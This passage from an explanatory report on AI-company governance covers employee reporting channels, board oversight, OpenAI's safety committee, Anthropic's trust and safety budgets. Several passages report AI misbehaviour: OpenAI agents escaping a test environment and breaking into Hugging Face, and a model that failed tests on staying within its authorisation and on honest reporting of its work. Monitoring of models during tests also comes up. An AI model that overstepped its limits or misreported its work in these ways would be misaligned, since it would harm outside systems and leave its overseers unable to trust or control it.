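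Congress could also change the protections Californians already have. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House's FRONTIER Act would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules, according to the office of a member who co-wrote it. The bill came from a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), which had its own section against retaliation. Employees would need to check whether any final version keeps the anonymous channel and the reports to directors.

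### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have published reporting policies, though Anthropic's covers much less. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published theirs, so outsiders cannot tell who at Google DeepMind would receive a report or how independent that person is.

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
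|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives a safety report | Compliance team, directly or through an anonymous line | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report concerns that officer |
| Independence of the recipient | No published detail on its distance from legal staff and executives | The officer also approves releases |
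| Use and outcomes | No published counts | No regular publication; some figures shared informally for an outside review |

OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, investigates, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. It tells the employee when the review has ended, but sets no deadline.

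OpenAI's new timelines, which AIWI praised, appear only in its misconduct procedure. OpenAI counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its frontier safety policy, as a safety concern. An employee with evidence that someone knowingly skipped a required test should therefore say in the first line of the report that the violation was intentional.

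AIWI found that OpenAI had fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. The policy still gives employees no way to appeal an outcome they disagree with, and it does not explicitly commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide both in practice, and the law applies to it regardless of what the policy says.

A clearer weakness of Anthropic's arrangement is that staff who suspect a release broke the policy report it to the officer who approved the release. The president receives reports about that officer's conduct, but an employee may not know whether a bad release was the officer's fault. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an update that expands the reporting channels and lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route could help people who are unsure of their facts.

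In the December version, Anthropic also committed to checking compliance with the policy through monitoring, internal reviews and external reviews. AIWI called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to publicly make such a commitment, although the company had not explained what it would measure.

### Resigning and speaking publicly

Some employees conclude that no internal channel will work. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get compute, and that safety had come second to products. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

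Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Evan Hubinger, who still works at the company, responded to his departure with a public statement.

One argument for resigning over a safety concern is that giving up money makes the concern more believable. Few people would give up a large sum for a worry they didn't have, so outsiders have reason to believe Coxon was sincere. Economists call this a costly signal. The signal is weaker when the person moves to a similar job at a competitor, as Leike did, and even giving up a great deal of money doesn't prove that the person is right. Leike's complaint about compute gave outsiders something specific to ask OpenAI about, which a general warning would not have done.

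But few people in a company understand the risk, know the systems and have their colleagues' trust. If one of Shlegeris's ten concerned employees resigns, the group may lose its best negotiator. The company can hire someone less worried, and the person who left no longer sees test results or hears about a release in time to object. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team after its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left. The team might not have survived anyway, but nobody of Leike's rank remained to defend it.

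Public criticism has sometimes changed internal rules. According to *Call on AI Companies*, OpenAI published its reporting policy only after public pressure over agreements that restricted what former staff could say about the company. OpenAI also set up its board's Safety and Security Committee within two weeks of Leike's posts. The dispute over those agreements was also under way then, so the committee cannot be credited to his resignation alone.

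The argument that leaving means losing influence is strongest for staff who still win some of their requests. Someone whose requests all fail loses little influence by leaving, and may achieve more with a precise public account. Staff can also refuse a particular task, put their reasons in writing and stay. This forces a manager to respond while the staff keep their access, though they may lose their jobs. Before taking any of these steps, staff should consult an independent lawyer, because confidentiality agreements may still bind them and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press.

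### Making a channel testable

Employees should be able to find out whether a reporting channel works without risking their careers. An acknowledgement deadline is the easiest feature to check, because the dates of the report and the reply are both on record. Two business days, OpenAI's target for acknowledging misconduct reports, would be reasonable for safety concerns too. The acknowledgement should include a case number and the name of the person handling the report, since an automatic email could otherwise meet the deadline.

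The person who receives a safety concern should be outside the reporting line of anyone who made the decision it is about. Staff can check this by asking who sets the recipient's pay and who can dismiss them. If the answer is the executive who approves releases, the company needs a second recipient, such as the head of internal audit or a non-executive director. SB 53 requires a "reasonable internal process" but does not specify who must run it.

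Writing down why a case was closed makes it harder for a concern to get lost in vague wording. For the engineer, the written reason would state whether the policy required the four tests, whether they had finished, who accepted the release and what will change. She could then correct an error or take the matter further, and an auditor could later check the reasons given in ten closed cases against the evidence. SB 53's monthly updates cover the actions a company takes, but the law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

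The board should also see how many reports arrived, how many were anonymous, how long the open ones have waited, how many led to a change, and how many people later complained of retaliation. Directors should read low numbers with care. In Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital units, the better-led units had higher recorded rates of drug errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to report them. If staff at a developer with 3,000 employees raise no safety concerns for a year, the directors should ask them whether they know the channel exists and would dare to use it.

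## What the board sees, decides and answers for

Directors rarely read test logs. Management sends them a few pages on safety inside a much thicker pack, and they question the executives who wrote those pages before deciding what to do. Their decisions therefore depend on what the executives chose to include. The board can note the report without acting on it, or it can halt the release. It can also set a limit, for example that only vetted customers may use a model, or attach a condition, such as a score that the safeguards must reach before release.

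### Where board oversight fails

Bad news often doesn't reach the board. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed board chairs of US nonprofit hospitals and published the results in 2010. No chair of a low-performing hospital thought it performed worse than the typical hospital. Filtered reports probably explain only part of this, since people also like to think well of a place they help run.

Directors may also lack the expertise to judge an accurate report. A former banker who can spot what is missing from a balance sheet may not know whether a model that completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks is harmless or alarming. They may also not know that the model might have completed 60% with better tools, so they end up judging the report by how confident the executive sounds.

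Boards also have little time for AI safety. A board that meets six times a year and gives it 40 minutes at each meeting spends four hours a year on it.

Even a well-informed board may have no practical way to delay a release. Its strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive, which is too drastic a way to get three more weeks of testing.

OpenAI's board used that power in November 2023, when four of its six members voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who also sat on the board. Their stated reason, according to Quartz, was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that he had repeatedly misled the board about how the company handled its safety procedures, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch, a year before the vote, from Twitter.

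More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they had given staff and investors little explanation and could not keep him out. A law firm hired by OpenAI later concluded that a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety, had caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. Toner's complaint and the law firm's conclusion can both be right, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if their dispute with him was about something else.

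### The duty of oversight

US directors also have a legal reason to care about what information reaches them. Most of the country's largest companies are Delaware corporations, and so is OpenAI. Delaware's courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them important information, and to respond to warnings from it.

The rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders can win such a case by showing either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system or that they had one and consciously ignored it. The first kind of failure requires "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight", according to the standard quoted in an article on Mondaq, a legal news site.

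For two decades hardly any shareholders met that standard. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries to go ahead after listeria in the company's ice cream killed three people. According to the shareholders, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report problems. Managers had received positive tests for listeria, but nothing in the minutes suggested that the directors knew. Blue Bell pointed out that regulators inspected its plants and that managers talked to the board about operations. The court did not accept that this amounted to board oversight of a risk that was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream.

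A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for staff to take safety concerns to.

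The McDonald's ruling of 2023 extended the duty to senior executives (officers). Shareholders accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upwards. By the same logic, a head of research who knowingly keeps a failed safety test from the board could be personally at fault. The judge later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings.

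Liability is still rare. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and must allege specific facts before they can question anyone under oath. The duty also applies mainly to breaches of the law. In 2009 a Delaware judge refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for missing the danger in subprime mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is not illegal. This limit matters less for the largest AI developers now that California's SB 53 makes it unlawful for them to break their own published safety frameworks.

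A written warning still changes a director's position, because bad faith depends on what the director knew. If the warning was in the board pack, the director has to explain what they did next and can't simply say they never saw it. Shareholders can demand certain company records before they sue, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed those demands largely to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. A warning in the board pack therefore matters more than the same warning in an email, because shareholders are more likely to obtain it.

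The law requires directors to respond to a warning, but those who discuss it and release the model anyway, for honest reasons, will usually win in court. *Marchand* is the best reply to the company lawyers who will conclude that it is safer to write less down, because Blue Bell's directors were hurt by what their minutes left out.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which executives brief on the safety tests for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until executives have dealt with its concerns. This power is smaller than dismissing the chief executive and easier to use. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent of management. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.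 The other members at the time of the announcement were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, who had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Sony's former general counsel Nicole Seligman.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The campaign group Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI originally planned a separate nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, before making the change, and they obtained several commitments about the committee.

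The agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) confirms that the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract must also give the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the business but can attend all its board meetings. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it makes material changes to the committee's authority.

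The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. It also notes that the attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". A state official can therefore enforce the nonprofit's duties without waiting for shareholders to sue.

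As chair, Kolter has a right to the information that the directors of the business receive, including anything extra they get on safety. If management withholds a test result from those directors, which was the problem Toner described, this right does not entitle him to see it.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there is no evidence that the nonprofit has ever made the business follow its values. That autumn, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever halted a release (UNB).

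### The committee and the 2026 pauses

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 gave the committee much to consider. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it held back a larger training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains these delays at length without mentioning the committee.

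In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up whenever a task gets difficult. CBS's account does not mention the committee either.

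The committee may have asked for these decisions in private, or executives may have acted early because they expected it to object. It may also have played no part. TechCrunch asked OpenAI in September what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents and got no answer, as Сизов (2026) relayed on a Ukrainian news site. OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty, without revealing anything confidential, by publishing one line for each major release stating whether the committee reviewed it and whether it set conditions.

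The committee's clearest power, its veto over releases, also comes too late for some dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so a veto could not have stopped them. The committee's approval right also covers development, but part-time directors cannot watch a training run, and OpenAI leaves that to staff. When its monitoring raises the most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Directors can still decide beforehand who has the authority to pause an activity, and ask afterwards whether anyone used it.

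The committee's technical expertise has improved. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He keeps a government post, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He is therefore unlikely to accept a green rating on a chart as sufficient evidence of safety. But he is one member of a committee, and he asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

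### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works differently, by choosing directors. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five people who have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove a growing share of its board. According to Anthropic's announcement, the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, gave trust-appointed directors a majority. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, is among the newest trustees, and Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in January.

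| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Power over a release | Can require safeguards or halt it | Must approve the risk report in one special case |
| Power over directors | None of its own; the foundation's full board appoints and removes directors of the business | Appoints and can remove a majority of the board |
| Published terms | Main powers set out in agreements with two attorneys general | Governing agreement not public |
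| Known use | No halt made public | Appointment of directors |

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) calls the trust "genuinely innovative" but criticizes it for working almost entirely out of sight. Trustees serve terms of only one year, and few outsiders understand the powers shareholders keep to override the trust. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, so they have an interest in recommending bodies like their own. However, it is easy enough to check the length of the terms and that the agreement is unpublished.

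The power to choose a majority of the board is considerable, but slow to use. A trustee who objects to one release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and replacing directors over a single model would be nearly as drastic as dismissing a chief executive. The trust is better suited to dealing with a company that drifts from its mission over several years, while OpenAI's committee is better suited to a dispute about one model in a given week, provided it hears about the dispute in time.

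OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed openly last summer about whether to pause. OpenAI held back training, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders can't see what either company's directors asked before management made these decisions.

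### Boards that can only advise

Some companies have set up ethics boards outside the normal chain of authority. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes two that failed. Google announced an external advisory council in 2019 and closed it a week later, after protests over some of its members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans to put Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. Axon paused the project after the resignations.

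An ethics board without binding power relies on management to consult it and listen to its advice. Schuett and colleagues warn that it can even do harm if other teams check risks less carefully because they assume the ethics board has done so. They think an ethics board works better when it has direct contact with the board of directors, ideally with the risk committee.

Meta's Oversight Board has both binding and advisory power. By July 2026 it had made over 200 decisions on whether particular posts should stay up, which Meta has to follow. It had also made over 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta had adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part. That is a respectable share for advice, but companies accept advice more readily when it is cheap to follow, and delaying a flagship AI model would be expensive. Staff who help design an advisory body can ask that management be required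 to answer each recommendation in writing by a set date, a modest duty that makes the body harder to ignore.

### What the EU code asks of a board

Commitment 8 of the safety and security chapter in the EU's Code of Practice sets out four kinds of responsibility that signatories assign, and who can hold each. Oversight goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and cannot also be in charge of the research or products that cause the risk. A person such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the arrangements work. The commitment also covers the resources these people need and the company's risk culture.

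The code includes signs of a healthy risk culture that a company can check: leaders explain the safety framework clearly, staff can challenge decisions, and pay does not encourage excessive risk-taking. Such a company also uses anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and it reminds its workers of its whistleblower policy every year.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both the EU code and Californian law. It makes the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for overseeing systemic risk "for EU purposes". Material changes to the framework go to that board and to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI will not deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. When it accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the conditions under which they might no longer hold. A director can then ask at each meeting whether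 any of those conditions has occurred.

The framework's page on responsibilities does not name an executive who owns each risk, or anyone who provides assurance to the board. It gives no amounts for safety staff or compute and has no section on risk culture. For more on who decides, it refers readers to an appendix of the company's Preparedness Framework. It is a public summary, so the full version may contain more. It also does not specify whether the Irish directors could hold back a release in Europe on their own, or whether their oversight is limited to reading about other people's decisions.

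### Evidence from banks and hospitals

No controlled study has tested whether stronger board oversight makes an AI developer safer. The closest evidence comes from industries with enough companies and bad outcomes for researchers to compare.

In "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk" (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored more than 70 large US bank holding companies on the standing of their risk managers. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned a larger fraction of the chief executive's pay. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and had an independent director with banking experience. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk in the next, measured by how far their shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days. Banks that had scored well before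 the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it.

Thomas Tsai and colleagues (2015) combined surveys of hospital boards in the United States and England with scores for day-to-day management. Hospitals with higher-rated boards had better management, and hospitals with better management provided better care. Where directors focused more on clinical quality, managers monitored it more closely.

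Both studies probably overstate what a company would gain by copying the structure. A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid reckless loans, and the officer then gets credit for caution the bank already had. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing banks with themselves over time, but a new, more careful chief executive could strengthen the risk officer and cut reckless lending in the same year. The bias could also go the other way if banks hire strong risk officers in response to dangerous portfolios. The hospital study compares hospitals at roughly one point in time, and good managers may make a board look good by giving it clear figures.

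The finding about standing is still the most useful for AI companies because it covers more than whether a risk officer exists. Staff can easily find out whether their head of safety ranks as high as the head of product, and whether that person speaks to directors without the chief executive present.

### What staff can change in the board's papers

Someone at about the level of an analyst or engineer often drafts the safety page that the board sees, or maintains its template. September's voluntary White House accord includes a board committee, so several companies may soon need a new template.

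Suppose the engineer's company from the earlier examples is about to release another model. Its policy requires "adequate safeguards" without giving a number, and all 20 tests have finished this time. The draft for the directors reads: "Cyber risk remains elevated. Evaluations are complete and mitigations are progressing well." A director can do nothing with this except nod. The engineer and the analyst who keeps the risk register propose another version, with invented figures here:

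> The board must decide whether to release the new model on 12 March, and to whom. In our tests the model broke into 9 of 30 well-protected systems without human help. Our current model broke into 2. The safeguards should stop customers from using this ability, but 90 of 1,000 simulated attacks got past them, and the safety team recommends a limit of 20. Each simulated attacker had two days. Real attackers would have longer, so 90 may be too low. Option A is to wait three weeks while we improve the safeguards. We expect this to get us below 20 and to lose us $12 million in sales. Option B is to release the model now to 200 vetted customers, which we expect to lose us $8 million. Option C is to release it to everyone now. The chief executive recommends B. The head of safety testing recommends A, because an attacker could steal a vetted customer's account.

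A director with no technical training can compare 9 with 2 and 90 with 20, and ask where the limit of 20 came from. The board might choose B but require vetted customers to log in with a physical security key, which neither executive had suggested. Without the sentence about the two days, the directors would probably treat 90 as a measurement of the real world.

The dissent line is the easiest part to add. The head of safety testing states any disagreement with management's recommendation in their own words, or writes "none", and nobody else may edit the answer. Executives may dislike having a disagreement on record, but the court dismissed the case against the McDonald's directors because they had responded to warnings. A dissent followed by a reasoned decision protects a board better than a record of unanimous agreement. It protects the dissenter less, so the line should be mandatory every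 time, which makes filling it in part of the job rather than an act of defiance.

Staff can also propose triggers that automatically send a report to the board, so that nobody has to judge whether the matter is serious enough. Sensible triggers include a release with an unfinished required test, a safety team objection that management overrules, and an AI agent that gets out of its test environment. It helps if triggers also apply when the company is unsure. OpenAI's framework treats a model as having crossed a danger threshold when the company can't rule it out, and with a trigger worded that way, directors hear about a problem earlier than they would if the company needed proof first.

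Directors soon start to skim if they receive reports of every safety event. Before proposing a threshold for what goes to the board, the analyst can try it on last year's records. If it would have sent the board 19 of 25 safety events, it is too low. If it would have sent three, she should check whether they include the event that directors later complained they had heard about too late.

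## How budgets for money, compute and staff time set the limits of safety work

A safety team's budget consists of money, compute, people and calendar time, meaning the days the team gets with a finished model before release. Running short of one can waste the others, since ten extra testers achieve little if the model reaches them the day before launch. If a board decides to wait three weeks for better safeguards, the team still needs people to do the work and processors that another team probably wants.

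### How each part shrinks

| Part | Request and approval | Reallocation | Quiet cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The team's head asks in the yearly budget round, and executives approve | Executives move it in mid-year reviews | Prices rise while the sum stays the same |
| Compute | Research leads ask for processor-hours, often every quarter | Executives give the hours to a more urgent training run | Safety jobs wait in the queue behind product jobs |
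| People | The team's head asks for posts, and an executive approves them | Managers lend testers to a launch | Nobody fills the post when someone leaves |
| Calendar time | The testing team agrees dates with the release manager | The release manager changes the schedule | The model arrives late and the launch date stays |

A company can cut its safety budget without announcing it. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports a former researcher's claim that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most work) had left by August 2024. If a company doesn't replace such staff, it has cut its safety budget, even if the approved number of posts stays the same.

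A safety team that asks for compute competes with the products that executives care about most, and compute is scarce even for those. When Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, asked why OpenAI had dropped video generation, Brockman replied that the company would not have enough compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

Money also buys less testing than it used to. The head of one testing company told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that a harder hacking test would need unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, or up to $1 million for ten. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save money, but it would mean letting an AI system probe other people's computers. Some outside testers told Axios that they now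 get days with a model before release instead of weeks.

Executives can put a release date ahead of safety work. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails in which two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could ship on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

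The reporters saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously, and the monitoring they wanted might not have covered the tests that went wrong. OpenAI's own findings make the employees' complaint more believable. The company already had monitoring software and used it on many training runs, but had not paid to use it everywhere, and these tests were not covered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

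### A testing team that is 300 hours short

Suppose a company plans four releases a quarter, and each needs 300 hours of testers' time, or 1,200 hours in all. Its three testers can each spend 300 hours a quarter on testing after meetings, holidays and repairs. That makes 900 hours, so the team has to drop 300 hours of planned testing. It can cut every release's tests by 25%, or test three releases fully and the fourth not at all.

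The company could delay the fourth release instead. The team works through 300 hours a month, so the wait would be one month. But if the company keeps planning four releases a quarter, the team will fall another month behind each quarter and be four months behind after a year. A fourth tester would let the team keep up, though finding and training one could easily take half a year.

A larger annual budget may not solve the problem for long. Once the fourth tester starts, the product teams might plan a fifth release. Testing would then take 1,500 hours that quarter, and the team would drop a fifth of it. Or the product teams might hand over each model two days before launch, which would leave even four testers with too little time.

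Suppose a safety team is 300 hours short of the time it needs for testing, and executives have turned down its request for a fourth tester. Only the safety team notices the shortage unless the company has a rule that no model ships until the tests on an agreed list are complete. Under that rule, the shortage delays a product launch and the head of product loses sales, so the head of product has a reason to ask for the fourth tester too. Executives may well listen to that request even though they turned down the safety team.

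The rule works only if the safety team controls the list. It also needs the two protections from the engineer's one-page proposal: a recorded reason for every removal and a named executive who accepts any missing test. The rule does not help research that might prove useful in three years, because such research never delays a launch.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI once tried to protect long-term research of this kind by reserving compute for it. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

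OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came out of the ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but the sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

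OpenAI's promise was hard to check from the start. The words "secured to date" based the amount on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the company had promised 20 units over four years, or five a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI later used 200 units a year, it could have kept its promise with 2.5% of its compute.

One source told Kahn that the team never learned how the company would count the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On that last reading, nobody could have proved before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken the pledge. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so alignment work elsewhere in the company might have counted, but Kahn's sources described only what the Superalignment team received.

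The team also depended on Sutskever's influence. He had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and never came back to work after Altman returned. The sources said nobody else on the team had the standing to win arguments about compute. Most of them thought the shortage got worse once Sutskever was gone, but one said it had existed from the beginning. The sources are anonymous former insiders who may hold grudges, and OpenAI has records that could settle the question, but Leike complained about compute under his own name.

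Staff who negotiate a similar promise can ask for terms that don't depend on a sympathetic leader. For example, a company could promise a named team 30,000 processor-hours every quarter and allow only a board committee to reduce the amount. The team would report how many hours it asked for, received and used, so everyone involved would know within three months if the company broke the promise.

### Ring-fences and ratios

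Those 30,000 hours would be a ring-fenced budget, meaning money, compute or staff time that nobody can move to another use without a stated approval. Ring-fencing suits research that has no deadline to make it urgent. But the protected amount can become a ceiling, because an executive can refuse further requests on the grounds that the team already has its own compute. The amount also goes out of date, since what was generous for last year's model may not cover half the tests for the next one.

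A safety budget set as a fixed ratio grows with the company. In "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (2024), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The number of papers is weak evidence of what companies spend, but it gives an idea of how far they thought the field was from a third. The proportion is a judgement about priorities, and nobody has shown that a third is enough or that a quarter is too little.

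The easiest way to meet a safety spending ratio is to relabel ordinary work as safety. For example, a company with a $300 million research budget might spend $20 million on safety but have promised to spend $100 million. If it reclassifies $50 million of existing work on reducing factual errors, protecting customer accounts and filtering spam, its reported safety spending rises to $70 million without any additional testing.

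Some of this relabelling would be honest. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers is both a technique for aligning AI and a way to improve the product. A company should therefore write down what counts as safety work before it adopts a ratio, and have someone outside the safety team check a sample of the projects. A ratio also ties safety spending to the total, so a company that halves its research budget after a bad year halves its safety spending too, even though the models its customers already use remain just as dangerous.

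Outsiders can't tell how close any developer is to a third, because companies publish only partial figures. Altman said in August 2026, in an interview that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is more specific, estimating that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model rather than training it), though the figure varies a great deal between tasks. This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 promise and is not a share of the company's total compute.

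The estimate still helps a testing team plan. A team with 12,000 processor-hours could once use them all for tests. If it must now monitor every test, and monitoring adds 20% to each test's processor time, it can run 10,000 hours of tests and needs the other 2,000 for monitoring. Unless someone raises its compute budget, the new monitoring requirement cuts its testing by a sixth.

### Triggers and charges

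OpenAI also ties some of its spending to what a model can do. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In August, when it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use by that model. With a trigger like this, spending rises as models become more dangerous, and the safety team doesn't have to argue for the money again each year.

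A trigger fails if the company measures too late, finds reasons to place a model just below the threshold, or ties the trigger to the wrong event. For example, the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a budget that started with release preparations would not have covered it.

A trigger also can't create trained staff or secure computers overnight. On 18 August OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra jobs on hold because it had not finished moving them to environments that met the stricter standard. It moved safety and alignment work first, which probably helped those teams more that month than extra money would have.

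Companies can also charge each product team for its own safety testing. A team with a risky product then pays more than one with a harmless product, and includes the cost in its business case. A bank can do the same with a division that wants to use a bought-in model for lending decisions. But a product team will look for the cheapest tests, and testers who depend on its payments may hesitate to give it bad news. Outside testers already face a similar problem. A former researcher at METR, which evaluates frontier models, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because access to unreleased models is voluntary.

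OpenAI's recent reorganisation raises a similar question about independence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company moved work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The article also gives the case for the move, which is that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while assessors who sit with the engineers know the models better. But the assessors' new managers also have launch dates to meet. Product teams can pay for testing without these drawbacks if the safety team sets the list of tests and the price, and the money goes through the finance department.

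None of these four forms has been used at AI developers long enough for a fair comparison. For testing before release, a capability trigger combined with the release rule looks strongest, because the amount of work rises with the danger and a shortage of resources delays the launch. Long-term research needs a ring-fenced budget. A ratio is more useful to outsiders comparing companies, provided the companies agree on what counts toward it.

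### Moving people and stopping other work

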